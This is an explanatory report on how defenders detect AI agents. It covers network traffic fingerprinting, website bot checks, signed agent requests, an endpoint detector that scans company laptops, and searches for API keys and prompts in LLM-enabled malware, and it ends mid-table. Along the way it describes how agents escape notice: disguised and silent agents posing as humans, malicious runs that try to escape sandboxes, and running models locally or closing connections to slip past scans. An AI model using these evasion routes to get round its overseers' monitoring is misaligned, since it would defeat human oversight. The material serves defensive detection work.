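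An agent's tools add network traffic. *ANT* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recorded 3,114 runs by agents whose scaffolds ran on the user's side of the connection, including Claude Code. When Claude Code searches the web, most of the traffic still goes to the model's provider, which carries out the search. When it fetches a page, a network observer also sees a look-up of the site's address and a download from that site. In the invoice task, the observer could therefore tell roughly when the agent fetched the exchange rate, but not which rate it received.

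*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025), by Zhang, Deng and colleagues, describes AgentPrint, a system that uses such patterns to identify agents. AgentPrint recognises GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users customise with their own instructions, files and tools. The researchers chose 50 popular GPTs and wrote 150 prompts for each, designed to make the agent use its special abilities. Software typed the prompts into a browser and recorded the traffic, which left 7,311 usable recordings.

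AgentPrint first converts each recording into a fixed-size grid of 7,200 numbers by dividing it into 1,800 equal time intervals and counting the packets and bytes sent in each direction during each interval. It then trains a neural network on 80% of the recordings, each labelled with the agent that produced it, and uses another 10% to tune the network and the last 10% to test it.

The classifier's test F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged 0.866 over the 50 agents. This score includes traffic from other websites that the browser loaded during the conversation. With only the traffic to OpenAI, it was 0.824. GPTs with unusual tools were the easiest to identify, while the classifier often confused those that mostly wrote text.

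The group's choices made the task easier than it would be in practice. It left out GPTs without special tools and discarded short text-only replies, the cases with the weakest patterns. It also assumed that the user talks to one agent at a time and does nothing else online.

AgentPrint also tests a different kind of agent from the one on the clerk's laptop. GPTs run on OpenAI's servers, so the recordings show the exchange between the browser and the agent, where tool calls appear only as pauses and bursts. The 0.866 result therefore doesn't carry over to an agent whose scaffold runs on the laptop. But the method does cover agents that run entirely in a provider's cloud, which leave no scaffold on the company's computers.

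Zhang and colleagues made the test more realistic by adding recordings of 166 GPTs that AgentPrint was not supposed to recognise. The score fell only slightly, to 0.848. But they added just 428 such recordings, so the test contained 17 familiar recordings for every unfamiliar one. In reality, most GPTs would be unfamiliar, since users had created more than 755,000 by October 2024.

### Identifying the model and the task

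In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) tested whether a classifier could identify three things from network traffic: the model, the category of prompt (such as summarising or writing code), and the type of task a team of agents was working on together (such as fixing a bug or analysing a contract). The first two tests used 60,000 single exchanges, in which ten models each answered 60 prompts 100 times. The third used teams of two to five agents.

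The figures in the paper's abstract, published in September, are higher than those in its detailed results.

| What the classifier infers | Choices | Accuracy by guessing | Abstract | Detailed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 10 | 10% | 97.7% | 95.7% |
| Category of prompt | 6 | 16.7% | 76.7% | 67.4% |
| Type of team task | 10 | 10% | Up to 90.7% | 85.3% and 86.0%, for two ways of organising the team |

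The detailed result for prompt category uses only the replies, which is a stricter test because prompts in some categories are much longer than in others, and the uploads alone gave 51.7%. But the classifier scored only 65.1% with all the traffic, so the stricter test doesn't explain the gap. The abstract also gives 2,838 team runs, while the description of the methods gives 3,970. All the results are far better than guessing, but the lower ones are safer to rely on because the paper explains how the group obtained them.

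The most informative features were bursts, which are unbroken sequences of packets in one direction. Burst statistics alone identified the model 94.2% of the time, compared with 30.2% for total volume and direction. The size of the smallest burst in a reply hardly varied for any one model, and it took eight different values across the ten models. This consistency probably comes from the software that serves the model. For example, if each streamed piece included the model's name, a longer name would make every piece longer.

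Pouryousef and colleagues therefore describe the result as a fingerprint of the whole serving system, not only the model. This makes it less useful to defenders, because a classifier trained on one provider's traffic may fail on another provider's copy of the same model, or on the same provider's traffic after a software update.

The test conditions also differed from those of a commercial service. Although the paper's title refers to cloud services, the researchers downloaded ten fairly small models and ran them on their own server. In the runs with teams of agents, every agent used the same local copy of Llama 3.2 3B, and the researchers recorded traffic on the machine's loopback interface, which carries data only within the machine. Traffic from a commercial service would have more variable delays, and the provider might batch or pad it.

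The classifier also chose from a fixed list of ten models, so it would label traffic from an eleventh as one of those ten. Accuracy fell only from 98.5% to 92.2% when the list grew from five models to 20, but every model in the test was still on the list.

Changes in how people use the models had a larger effect. Accuracy at naming the model fell from 93.2% to 69.5% when the researchers added instructions around the prompts, and to between 75.0% and 88.8% when they changed the temperature. For the teams, accuracy depended on how the agents were organised. In some teams a central planner handled all communication, while in others the agents talked to one another directly. A classifier was right 83% of the time when it was trained and tested on the same kind of team, but only 52% when it was trained on one kind and tested on the other. A defender who doesn't know how an unapproved agent works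 is closer to the second situation.

### From the laboratory to 10,000 machines

None of these four studies includes ordinary traffic such as video calls, backups or web browsing. Their classifiers separate one agent, model, topic or task from another. A company's security team first needs to know whether a machine is running an agent at all, and the classifiers' scores don't measure how well they can detect that.

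The address a machine contacts is a simpler clue. In Help Net Security's *AI agent detection signals that still work when agents look human*, Zohaib Ahmed, head of Resemble AI, recommends looking for machines that contact model providers without a business reason. But an address can't distinguish an agent from an employee chatting with the same provider's model, so a classifier might still be useful for that.

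Even a good classifier can raise more false alarms than correct ones when agents are rare. Suppose a company has 10,000 machines and agents run on 20 of them. A classifier flags 95% of the machines with agents and 1% of the machines without (its false positive rate). It will flag 0.95 × 20 = 19 machines with agents and 0.01 × 9,980 ≈ 100 without. Only 16% of its alarms are correct, although it classifies 99% of the machines correctly.

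The table shows what happens if the company improves the classifier, narrows the search or adds another check.

| Method | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 machines, 1% false positive rate | 19 | 100 | 16% |
| All 10,000 machines, 0.19% false positive rate | 19 | 19 | 50% |
| Only 500 machines that contact a model provider, 1% false positive rate | 19 | 5 | 80% |
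| The same 500 machines, 10% false positive rate | 19 | 48 | 28% |
| All 10,000 machines, two independent checks with 95% detection and a 1% false positive rate each | 18 | 1 | 95% |

Raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% would add only one true alarm, so the false positive rate matters far more. Narrowing the search to the 500 machines works well if the false positive rate stays at 1%. But 480 of them belong to people who use the same providers for other things, and their traffic is the most likely to resemble an agent's, so their false positive rate could easily be 10%. Narrowing the search also misses any agent that uses a local model.

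The two checks in the last row help so much only because their errors are independent. Two traffic classifiers would probably make mistakes on the same machines. A better second check is to find out which program opened the connection, but this requires access to the machine.

The number of false alarms also depends on what the classifier judges. If it judges each connection separately, with a false positive rate of 1%, a laptop that opens 100 connections a day has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm on any given day.

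### A test with malicious runs

Li and colleagues' data show the same problem in a real test. They trained 13 existing methods to tell malicious agent runs from harmless ones. In the malicious runs, agents attacked a practice website, wrote harmful code or tried to get out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. The test set had 189 harmless runs and 20 malicious ones. The counts in the table were calculated from the published rates.

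| Method | Accuracy | Malicious runs caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never raising an alarm | 90.4% | 0 of 20 | 0 of 189 |
| AWF | 90.4% | 3 of 20 | 3 of 189 |
| FlowLens | 92.3% | 4 of 20 | 0 of 189 |
| Deep Fingerprinting | 97.6% | 17 of 20 | 2 of 189 |

All 13 methods had an accuracy above 90%, but so would a program that never flagged a run as malicious, because more than 90% of the runs were benign. Seven of the methods caught fewer than half of the malicious runs.

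Deep Fingerprinting, a method that other researchers developed to identify websites, did far better. But if 20 of 10,000 agent runs were malicious, at its measured rates it would raise 17 true alarms and about 106 false ones, much as in the hypothetical company. Its false positive rate is also uncertain, because two false alarms in 189 runs are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to nearly 4%. Showing that a method's rate is below 0.19% would take about 1,600 harmless runs with no false alarms.

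Detection also depended on the type of misuse. Four methods caught nearly every attack on the practice website but none of the other malicious runs. An agent attacking a website sends many unusual requests, whereas an agent writing harmful code produces much the same traffic as one writing ordinary code.

The classifiers recovered less about harmless work. The best one identified the right scenario out of five in 72.7% of runs and often confused similar kinds of research. The classifiers identified single steps, such as searching or fetching a page, with 35.5% to 46.2% accuracy across 47 categories. Li and colleagues removed the network addresses so that the classifiers couldn't rely on them. A company's network team would have those addresses and might do better.

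Traffic that looks like a call to a model may come from ordinary malware rather than an agent. Akamai, which sells security services, found malware that sent its commands and stolen data through a web address styled like OpenAI's chat interface.

### Exposure of lawful users

The method that could help a company find an unapproved agent can also expose people who use agents lawfully. Zhang and colleagues built AgentPrint to show this. After identifying which agents someone used, they guessed the person's occupation from about a dozen categories. With three guesses per person, they were right for 69.1% of 49 real people, 58.9% of simulated users in all jobs, and 73.9% of simulated users in jobs where AI can help with many of the tasks.

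The result for real people is weaker than it looks. The participants listed the agents they would use at work, and the researchers simulated AgentPrint's errors instead of recording the participants' traffic. Also, 33 of the 49 people belonged to the three most common categories, so naming those three for everyone would have been right 67% of the time. The single-guess result is better evidence of a leak, because the guess was right for 46% of the participants, while always guessing "manager" would have been right for 27%.

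Using some agents reveals facts more sensitive than the user's occupation. Zhang and colleagues had a language model rate 12,432 widely used GPTs, and it classified 456 of them as revealing something about the user's health. An observer can see other facts without a classifier, such as the hours at which an employee contacts a model provider.

Protecting users' privacy conflicts with detecting agents. McDonald and Bar Or tested three protections that providers could add: random padding, sending tokens in batches, and inserting extra packets. Each made it harder to infer topics, but none prevented it. These measures would probably also obscure the traffic patterns that a company's network team uses to detect agents. A team that only wants to find unapproved agents can avoid part of the conflict by checking addresses first, which reveals less about employees' work than using a classifier to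 infer their tasks.

### What a website receives

The website's operator can read the requests directly because its server decrypts them, so it doesn't need to infer anything from packet sizes. It receives the address of each page the visitor requests, the visitor's network address, and a line of text called the User-Agent, in which the visiting software identifies itself. Scripts on the page can also record how the visitor moves the pointer, types and scrolls.

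The more an agent does on a site, the more evidence the site has for distinguishing it from a person. The invoice agent's single request to the exchange-rate site is not enough to tell the two apart, but a shop where an agent signs in, compares products and pays can examine many more actions.

Ahmed divides agents into three types by how they present themselves. A declared agent names itself in the User-Agent header or signs its requests. An undeclared agent doesn't identify itself, but it makes no effort to hide the usual signs of browser-automation software. A disguised agent changes its stated identity or its browser's characteristics to look like an ordinary visitor. Ahmed considers disguised agents nearly impossible to detect with tools that rely on such characteristics.

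One product can belong to different types at different times. Maynard, who works on security strategy at Akamai, says OpenAI's agent Dots signs its requests when it works from OpenAI's cloud but not when it works through the customer's computer. He calls agents without a verifiable identity "silent" and includes Meta's Muse and another agent, Instinct, among them. Both run in the cloud and operate a browser much as a person would.

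Silent agents are a particular problem for banks. A customer may give an agent a password and ask it to check a balance. If the agent then moves money, the bank receives a valid request from a signed-in customer and can't tell from it whether the customer wanted the transfer. According to Maynard, JPMorgan blocked outside agents from customer accounts on 13 October 2026, and Bank of America requires a person to approve any payment. Amazon had already blocked Muse from its shop on 20 September, after Meta refused to keep the agent out.

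### Signed requests

A website needs evidence to trust an agent's declared name, because any program can put any name in the User-Agent. Search engines solved this problem by publishing the network addresses that their crawlers use, so a website can check whether a visitor using the name Googlebot comes from Google. This doesn't work for an agent on a customer's own computer, because the agent shares its address with everything else on the household's network.

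Web Bot Auth is a proposed way for agents to prove their identity with a digital signature. The company that runs the agent creates two linked keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. Its software signs each request with the secret key, and the signature covers the website's name and an expiry time. The website checks the signature with the published key. An impostor can copy the agent's name but can't produce a valid signature without the secret key.

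The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards, published a general method for signing web requests in 2024 and set up a working group on Web Bot Auth in 2025. Adoption is incomplete. Muse and Instinct don't sign their requests, and in autumn 2026 Maynard still described agent identity as something the industry was building.

A valid signature proves only which company's key signed the request. It doesn't show that the customer asked for the purchase, or that the agent understood the request correctly. A missing signature proves even less, because people don't sign their requests either. Signatures can help a website admit agents it trusts, but not find agents that don't identify themselves.

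When agents don't sign their requests, many websites recognise a known agent by its typical combination of request headers and behaviour. Maynard warns that other programs can imitate both. If a shop exempts a familiar shopping agent from its checks, any bot that imitates the agent well enough gets the same exemption.

### Impostors

Criminals already use agents' names in this way. The figures come from Cequence, a security company that analyses its customers' traffic. Cequence benefits when companies worry about bots, and its customers' websites may not be typical.

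Help Net Security's *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* reports that one online marketplace received 414,210 visits in one week of October under the name of a popular consumer agent. Every visit went to the sign-in page and ended in an error. The visits came from attackers trying stolen usernames and passwords in bulk. Counting visits by name alone would have wrongly attributed them to the agent. They outnumbered all the genuine agent visits that Cequence counted across five industries that week by about 1.5 to one.

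Other bots used agents' names while searching websites for passwords, keys and administrators' pages. According to Cequence's index of 23 November, as reported by Infosecurity Magazine, these visits rose from fewer than 30 a day in May to a peak of about 1,450 in mid-October. Such visits made up 63% of all visits under the names of Perplexity's agents. Cequence points out that any bot can claim any name, so the figure doesn't implicate Perplexity.

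The index also shows why it has become worthwhile to impersonate an established agent. Among established agents, the share of visits that involved signing in, booking, buying or managing an account rose from 1.4% in May to 13% in November. The share rose because the number of these visits grew by 240%, while the number of visits that only read pages fell by 73%. As more genuine agents sign in and buy things, websites have more reason to let through visitors that use those agents' names.

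### The browser update

Cequence also found the reverse case, in which automated visitors looked like people. In September, the day after a large consumer platform launched a personal agent, a new stream of visits began arriving at a telephone company's websites. Within three weeks it grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The visitors presented themselves as ordinary desktop browsers, signed in, passed the extra security check, looked at bills and added phones to shopping baskets.

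A browser update exposed a stream of automated visits to a telephone company's website. The company's customers took about two weeks to adopt the new version, while the suspicious stream went from almost no use of it to about 98% in roughly 48 hours. Individual people don't update that closely together, but a company that manages a fleet of browsers in the cloud can update them all at once. The telephone company let the visits continue under monitoring because Cequence had rated more than 270,000 of them as automated but not malicious.

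The update is good evidence that one operator controlled the browsers, but weaker evidence that a language model did. A large organisation that updates its employees' computers centrally would cause a similar jump, and so would an ordinary scripted bot. The link to the new agent rests mainly on timing. The method also works only for groups, because a single visit with the new version looks like any other. Cequence had to separate the stream from other visitors before it could measure how fast the stream updated.

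### Judging visitors by what they do

Cequence advises websites to judge visitors by their behaviour instead of the name they give. The marketplace's impostors were easy to judge this way because they visited only the sign-in page and failed to sign in every time, which no genuine customer does. For harder cases, Ahmed suggests combining the timing of clicks and typing with a search for many sessions that share a goal.

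Cequence says behavioural analysis blocked 3.51 million unauthorised login attempts at one consumer brand in 31 days, and that about 82% of them had scored too low to trigger conventional bot detection. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many real customers the analysis blocked by mistake. A shop has the same base-rate problem as the company with 10,000 machines, unlike a decoy server, which has no real customers to block.

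The harm from a mistake also depends on the page. In a sample of 281,627 agent visits that Cequence examined in mid-October, 85% only read pages or compared products. Blocking such a visitor may lose a sale, while admitting it usually does little harm. Admitting a visitor is riskier when it tries to pay, add a new payee or take control of an account. Maynard and Cequence therefore recommend letting agents browse and saving strict checks for those actions. A bank or shop can then ask the customer to confirm a payment without first deciding whether a person or an agent requested it.

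## How can a defender find an agent on a company's own machines?

A company can see far more on its own laptops than a website can see about its visitors, including which program is using each network connection. To identify an agent, the company needs to know that the same program both runs commands and connects to a language model, because a lot of ordinary software does one or the other.

Most of these agents aren't hidden. Canale and Soulis designed their detector to find agents that employees install to get work done, and agents that developers and analysts write themselves in a few dozen lines of code. They don't claim it can find an agent that someone who controls the machine is determined to hide.

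### Behavioural twins

Security software has long caught unknown malicious programs by their behavior, for example when a document editor suddenly starts a command shell. The invoice agent is harder to identify this way. It keeps an encrypted connection to a distant service and runs commands between messages, but package installers do much the same when they download software components and run their set-up scripts. So do code editors with a built-in command window and the scripts that administrators use to manage accounts.

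Canale and Soulis divide everything observable about a running program into identity and behaviour. Identity covers every name or address that reveals which product or service is involved, such as the program's publisher or the site it contacts. Behaviour covers the rest, including which processes the program starts and the number, timing and volume of its connections. Two programs are behavioural twins if they have the same behaviour but different identities. A detector that uses only behaviour must give both twins the same result, so if only one of them is an agent, the detector either misses it or raises a false alarm on the other.

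A twin of the invoice agent would be a copy of its scaffold that ran the same commands but contacted a courier's parcel-tracking service, on the same schedule, instead of the model's provider.

As Canale and Soulis say, this argument is trivial. How much it matters in practice depends on how closely ordinary programs resemble agents, and programs that behave exactly like agents are probably rare outside experiments. A package installer mostly downloads, while the invoice agent's uploads grow with every step. A detector that measured volume and timing might tell the two apart, but Canale and Soulis leave that test to future work. They argue for using identity because a laptop usually shows directly which service a program is contacting, so a defender doesn't need to infer it from packet sizes.

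Identity alone can't separate the agent from a chat program that uses the same provider, though only the agent runs commands on the laptop.

### Six layers of evidence

Canale and Soulis sort the traces an agent leaves on a Windows machine into six layers. The table compares Claude Code with a short home-made Python agent, both on the first author's laptop.

| Layer | Claude Code | Home-made agent |
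|---|---|---|
| Software identity (file name, location, publisher) | Recognisable from its location | Only the name of the Python interpreter |
| Running processes | Starts command shells | Starts a command shell |
| Network connections | Connected to Anthropic | Connected to Anthropic |
| Installation records | Editor extension, software package and launcher | None |
| Settings and stored data | Its own folders | None |
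| History of use | Recent activity in its history folder | None |

A software inventory checks the first and fourth layers, so it would list Claude Code but miss the home-made agent. A defender can detect the home-made agent only by its connection and its shell, which both disappear when it stops running.

### How the detector joins the evidence

Agent Detector, the researchers' open-source program, scans a laptop once an hour, and each scan takes about 0.15 seconds. It has a catalogue of 39 known tools and 184 entries for the addresses of model services, including aggregators.

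The hardest step is matching a connection to a service, because Windows records the numerical address at the other end but not the name. Anthropic publishes a range of addresses that it uses only for its models, so the detector can identify connections to them by address alone. Many other providers use content-delivery networks, whose servers handle traffic for unrelated websites from the same addresses. For these, the detector checks the DNS cache, where Windows temporarily stores the names it has recently looked up and the addresses it received.

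The detector reports a probable agent when a program other than a web browser is connected to a model service and has started a shell or script interpreter. It also looks for signs of a local model, settings that send model requests to an unfamiliar address, and programs that supply agents with tools. Each finding is rated for confidence. A connection to a dedicated address is rated medium by itself, but one identified through the DNS cache is rated low unless the program has also started a shell. The researchers count only medium- and high-confidence findings as detections.

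Agent Detector shows the user a notice listing the unapproved agents, which returns at every scan until they are gone. It doesn't block anything, and Canale and Soulis argue that blocking agents too early pushes people towards personal devices, where the company sees nothing. Although the tool doesn't read prompts or documents, its hourly findings add up to a timeline of when each person works with an agent. French law requires employers to tell staff about such monitoring beforehand and, in companies with at least 50 employees, to consult the works council.

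### A test with 24 programs

The researchers tested the detector on one laptop with 12 synthetic agents, three AI components that are not agents (such as a program that calls a model but has no tools), and nine harmless workloads. The tests did not use a real model. Each agent typically contacted a model service every five seconds with an invalid access key, was rejected, and sent a harmless command to an open shell. Three of the harmless workloads ran the same scripts as agents but contacted other services, such as a public library of software packages. The rest included installing a package and building a program.

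For comparison, Canale and Soulis wrote three simple detectors. One looked for the file names of known agents. The other two were behavioural rules that flagged programs with an encrypted web connection that had also started a shell. The narrower rule applied only to script interpreters and similar programs, and the broader one to any program. The researchers ran everything five times, and the table gives the majority result.

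| Detector | Agents found (of 12) | Harmless workloads flagged (of 9) | AI components flagged (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known file names | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Behavioural rule, interpreters only | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Behavioural rule, any program | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 3 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and the package installation. Both missed the agent that used a local model and the one that worked through a browser instead of a shell. On the researcher's own laptop, the broader rule correctly flagged Claude Code but also flagged the code editor and the Windows desktop.

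The researchers built the twins to match what the behavioural rules measure, so the twins were bound to set off false alarms. Including more twins would make the rules appear less accurate. Nine of the narrower rule's 13 alarms were correct (69%), but without the three twins, nine of ten would have been.

Agent Detector's perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge. They changed two of its rules after seeing how earlier versions did on the same test. One version had flagged a harmless workload, and the next had missed the four agents whose providers use content-delivery networks. The detector found two of the 12 agents in only three of five runs. When the researchers repeated the whole test with administrator rights, it found 11 agents. It raised no false alarms on nine workloads, but with so few workloads its true false positive rate could still be as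 high as about a third, far more than a company with thousands of machines and few agents could tolerate.

The test also lacked the harmless program most likely to confuse this detector, one that calls a model and starts a shell but isn't an agent. The invoice workflow could be such a program, because a programmer has fixed every step, but it sends each file to a model and might start a shell to convert a PDF. If it did, Agent Detector's main rule would report it as a probable agent. Some companies might not consider that a mistake, because they may want to know about any unapproved program that sends invoices to a provider.

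### Evidence that disappears

Windows deletes an entry from the DNS cache after a period set by the service's operator. To test how this affects detection, Canale and Soulis ran synthetic agents that each kept a single connection open to one of four providers behind content-delivery networks. In each of three trials, they scanned every 15 seconds for six minutes. All 12 agents stayed connected throughout, but the detector could not identify any of the connections after 295 seconds. It could identify the connection to OpenAI, whose entries last at most a minute, for 55 seconds in one trial, ten seconds in another and not at all in the third.

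At that rate, a scan at a random moment would identify an hour-long connection about one time in 12 at best, and one time in 60 for OpenAI. Agents that close idle connections and open new ones are easier to identify, because each new connection usually involves a fresh look-up. The agents did this in a second phase of the experiment, and the detector identified the connection in 25 of the 31 scans that found an agent connected.

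But an agent that closes its connections is invisible between calls. The researchers ran one that contacted Anthropic every ten seconds and closed the connection after five. They scanned for it at 40 random moments and found it 15 times, or 38%, with a margin of error from 23% to 54%. Only four scans caught both the connection and a shell, so the detection rate would be about one in ten behind a content-delivery network, where a scan needs both.

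Each scan has a 38% chance of finding a running agent, so the overall chance depends on how long the agent works. If it runs through an eight-hour day and the scans are independent, eight hourly scans have a 98% chance of finding it at least once (1 − 0.625⁸). If it works for ten minutes a day, the chance is about 6%, because only one day in six has a scan during those ten minutes. The invoice agent is closer to the second case. A system that recorded every look-up and every new process as it happened would not depend on the timing of scans, and Windows monitoring tools can already collect these records. Canale and Soulis did not test such a system. It would produce much more data and would still have to recognise the service.

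The catalogue of services and tools also goes out of date. GitHub Copilot's command-line tool and the version built into a code editor now share a settings folder, so a check against an earlier catalogue reported leftovers of the command-line tool on a laptop that didn't have it.

An agent that a scan misses may leave more unapproved software behind, because agents write scripts and set up automatic jobs, some of which call models themselves. Canale and Soulis model this with a stock of unapproved tools. Each month the company retires a share δ of them, a share φ can create further tools, and each of those creates σ new ones. The stock is multiplied by 1 − δ + σφ each month, and employees and their agents add more, so it grows exponentially when σφ exceeds δ. If σφ is 10% and the company retires 5% a month, the stock grows by at least 5% a month and doubles in 14 months or less. If the company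 retires 15%, the stock levels off. These numbers are illustrative, and the researchers know of no measurement of σ.

### Programs that carry their own instructions

A defender can find some programs that use a hosted model without seeing them run. To use a commercial model, a program normally has to send a prompt and an access key, a long string of characters that identifies the account to charge. Many programmers store both in the program's file, where they remain readable text even though the rest is machine code.

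Attackers who build a model into malicious software often include the API key and the prompt in the program. Antivirus programs traditionally look for fragments of known malicious code, which works badly when a model writes new code on each victim's machine. But the key and the prompt stay the same in every copy, so defenders can search for them. Keys are especially easy to search for because each provider gives them a recognisable format. OpenAI's keys, for example, contain an encoded identifier that a simple text pattern can match.

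In 2025, researchers at SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, used these patterns to search a year of files on VirusTotal, a service where people upload suspicious files for checking. *LABScon25 Replay*, by Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro, reports that the search found over 7,000 files containing more than 6,000 different keys. The researchers also searched for text structured like a prompt and had a small language model judge whether each prompt looked malicious.

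Most of the 7,000 files were harmless, according to *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* (Paganini, 2025). They typically contained keys leaked by accident. A key shows only that a program uses a model, so sorting the files depended largely on searching them for prompts. That search found tools for breaking into computers, an agent for looking up people, and imitations of WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals.

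The best-known discovery was MalTerminal, a Windows program that uses GPT-4 to write either ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, or code that gives an attacker remote control of the machine. It contacts an address that OpenAI switched off in late 2023, so it must be older than that (Dataconomy, 2025), and it is possibly the earliest known malware with a built-in language model. SentinelLABS found no evidence that anyone had used it in an attack, and it may have been a demonstration or a tool for testing defences. It is probably closer to a workflow than an agent, since the published descriptions mention no loop that returns results to the model.

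A company could run the same search on its own computers. If a home-made agent's file contained the key or prompt, the search would find it even when the agent wasn't running, which would cover some of the cases that an hourly scan misses. It would also find approved agents and ordinary apps with a chat feature, so someone would have to review the results. The search also requires reading the contents of employees' files. Agent Detector avoids this by recording only whether a setting that normally holds a key exists.

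### What happens when a provider revokes a key

The provider can also cancel a stored key, which cuts off the model for every copy of the program that uses the key, including copies that no defender has found. MalTerminal has already lost access to its model because the address it contacts no longer works.

Providers seem to cancel exposed keys often. Fishbein's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* describes a separate search of VirusTotal that found 647 keys, mostly in Android apps. About 99.5% no longer worked when tested, and the few that did were developers' mistakes. Fishbein infers that providers search VirusTotal for their own keys. That is plausible, but many of the files were old, so some keys may have expired or been replaced by their owners.

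Revoking a key is less useful against an attack in progress. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that a network of hijacked computers used leaked credentials to make millions of calls to language models in about 24 hours before anyone revoked the credentials. The invoice run takes only 21 calls. A malicious program that needed no more than that would finish long before the provider reacted, so revoking the key mostly protects later victims. If the key was stolen, revoking it also cuts off the rightful owner's software until they install a new key.

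### Google's count of malware that uses models

In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* listed five malicious programs that involve language models, three of which attackers had used in real operations. Google's later reports added HONESTCUE in February 2026, according to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*, and PROMPTSPY in May, according to CircleID's *AI-Driven Cyber Threats Are Growing, Google Warns*.

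| Program | Google's report | Model it uses |
|---|---|---|
| FRUITSHELL | November 2025, used in operations | None; its prompts target security software that uses a model |
| PROMPTSTEAL | November 2025, used in operations | Hosted, through the company Hugging Face |
| QUIETVAULT | November 2025, used in operations | AI tools already on the victim's machine |
| PROMPTFLUX | November 2025, experimental | Hosted, Google's Gemini |
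| PROMPTLOCK | November 2025, experimental | Local |
| HONESTCUE | February 2026, not linked to any campaign | Hosted, Gemini |
| PROMPTSPY | May 2026 | Hosted, Gemini |

Only four of the seven call a hosted model themselves. PROMPTSTEAL, which a Russian state group used against Ukraine in June 2025, was the first program that Google saw querying a model during a real operation. It asks the model for commands that collect documents, then runs them without checking. PROMPTFLUX contains a key for Gemini, and Google disabled the accounts and other assets connected with it. Google had an unusual advantage in that case because it both investigated the program and provided the model.

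The other programs show the limits of searching for keys and prompts. QUIETVAULT uses AI tools that the victim has installed, so it carries a prompt but doesn't need a key. A detector would find a familiar agent running and would have to work out which program started it. HONESTCUE's stored prompts are harmless when read alone, according to @IT's *「攻撃者もAIリソースが欲しい」 Googleが暴く9つの最新AI悪用事例* (2026). A classifier that judges prompts by their wording could therefore miss them.

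An attacker's agent does not have to run on the victim's machine. In November 2026, Google reported on cooperating agents that looked for flaws in popular web applications and attacked them without human help. Google found the agents on a server that also held data stolen from victims. Searching the victims' computers for keys or prompts would not have revealed these agents. However, Google's analysts say that current attack agents leave traces in network traffic and code that make them easier to catch.

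### Do commercial security tools already suffice?

For *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, collected 405 malicious files with some connection to AI and checked how many had reached computers that the company's products protect. Only 12 had, and all 12 raised alerts. Unit 42 concludes that existing behavioural detection is enough, because AI changes how attackers write malicious code but not how the code runs.

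The 12 files can't support that conclusion for programs that call a model while running. Seven were versions of one ransomware program that attackers had probably written with a model's help. The others were conventional malware that AI had helped to write or deliver, or that came with AI-themed bait. Unit 42 doesn't describe any of the 12 as contacting a model after installation. The records from protected computers also end in June 2025, the month Google identified PROMPTSTEAL. Researchers already knew about every file, which probably made the files easier to recognise. The study is better evidence that most AI-related malware never reaches a company, since about 97% of the files in the study turned up only in research collections and test systems.

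Unit 42 and Canale and Soulis disagree less than they seem to, because they are trying to detect different things. Ransomware deletes backups and disables antivirus software whether or not a model wrote it, and behavioural detection can recognise these actions as hostile. The clerk's invoice agent does only what the clerk asked. The company would object to it only because nobody approved it, and its behaviour doesn't reveal whether anyone did.

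The closest commercial equivalent to Agent Detector for unapproved agents is a feature of Microsoft's Defender that finds AI agents on company computers. Canale and Soulis describe it from Microsoft's documentation. It recognises agents from a list of named products, so it would miss the home-made script, and it doesn't notify the user. Canale and Soulis did not run it or any other commercial product on their 24 programs, and they know of no earlier academic work that compares behavioural rules with combined evidence in the same test. They propose next running their detector silently for a few weeks on a group of employees' laptops, after informing the staff, to measure how common unapproved agents are and how often the detector raises false alarms.

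## Does running the model on the same machine hide an agent?

Running the model on the same machine hides an agent from anyone who watches for calls to a provider, but it puts gigabytes of new evidence on that machine. With a local model, the clerk's invoice agent would not need an access key that a provider could cancel, but the laptop would have to store the weights, load them into memory and do all the model's calculations.

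### How large and how slow a local model is

The size of a model's weights in bytes is roughly its number of parameters (the individual stored numbers) times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. To fit models onto ordinary computers, developers round each parameter to fewer bits, often 4 instead of 16. At 4 bits, a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 4 GB instead of 16 GB, and one with 70 billion takes about 35 GB.

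Real files are often somewhat larger because developers store some parameters with more bits. For OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which have 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, the formula gives 10 GB and 60 GB at 4 bits, but the files take about 14 GB and 65 GB, according to *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025).

The model also needs working memory for its KV cache, where it saves intermediate results for each token. Synacktiv, a security company that runs the larger gpt-oss model on its own hardware, explains that the cache spares the model from repeating earlier calculations for every new token. An 8-billion-parameter model of a common design stores about 131 KB per token. The invoice agent's last call to the model carries about 140 KB of text, or roughly 35,000 tokens, so the cache would take about 4.6 GB. That is more than the weights take, and together they need almost 9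 GB. A laptop with 8 GB of memory couldn't finish the run this way, and one with 16 GB would use more than half of its memory.

Someone also has to put the weights on the laptop. At 100 megabits per second, 4 GB takes five minutes and 20 seconds to download, and 35 GB takes 47 minutes.

A standard model reads all its weights to produce each token, so memory speed limits how fast it can write. On a machine that reads memory at 50 GB per second, a 4 GB model can write at most 12.5 tokens per second and a 35 GB model about 1.4. If each of the invoice agent's 21 replies is 100 tokens long, the small model needs nearly three minutes to write them all and the large one about 25, plus the time to read the prompts. A good graphics card has much faster memory, but on an ordinary laptop the processor would be busy during every reply, whereas with a hosted model it is mostly idle. A network observer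 can see a hosted agent alternate between model calls and tools in its traffic. With a local model, that pattern would appear in the processor load instead.

### What a defender's tools record

A company's tools record these traces in different places, and some of the traces last much longer than others.

| Trace | Where it shows up | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
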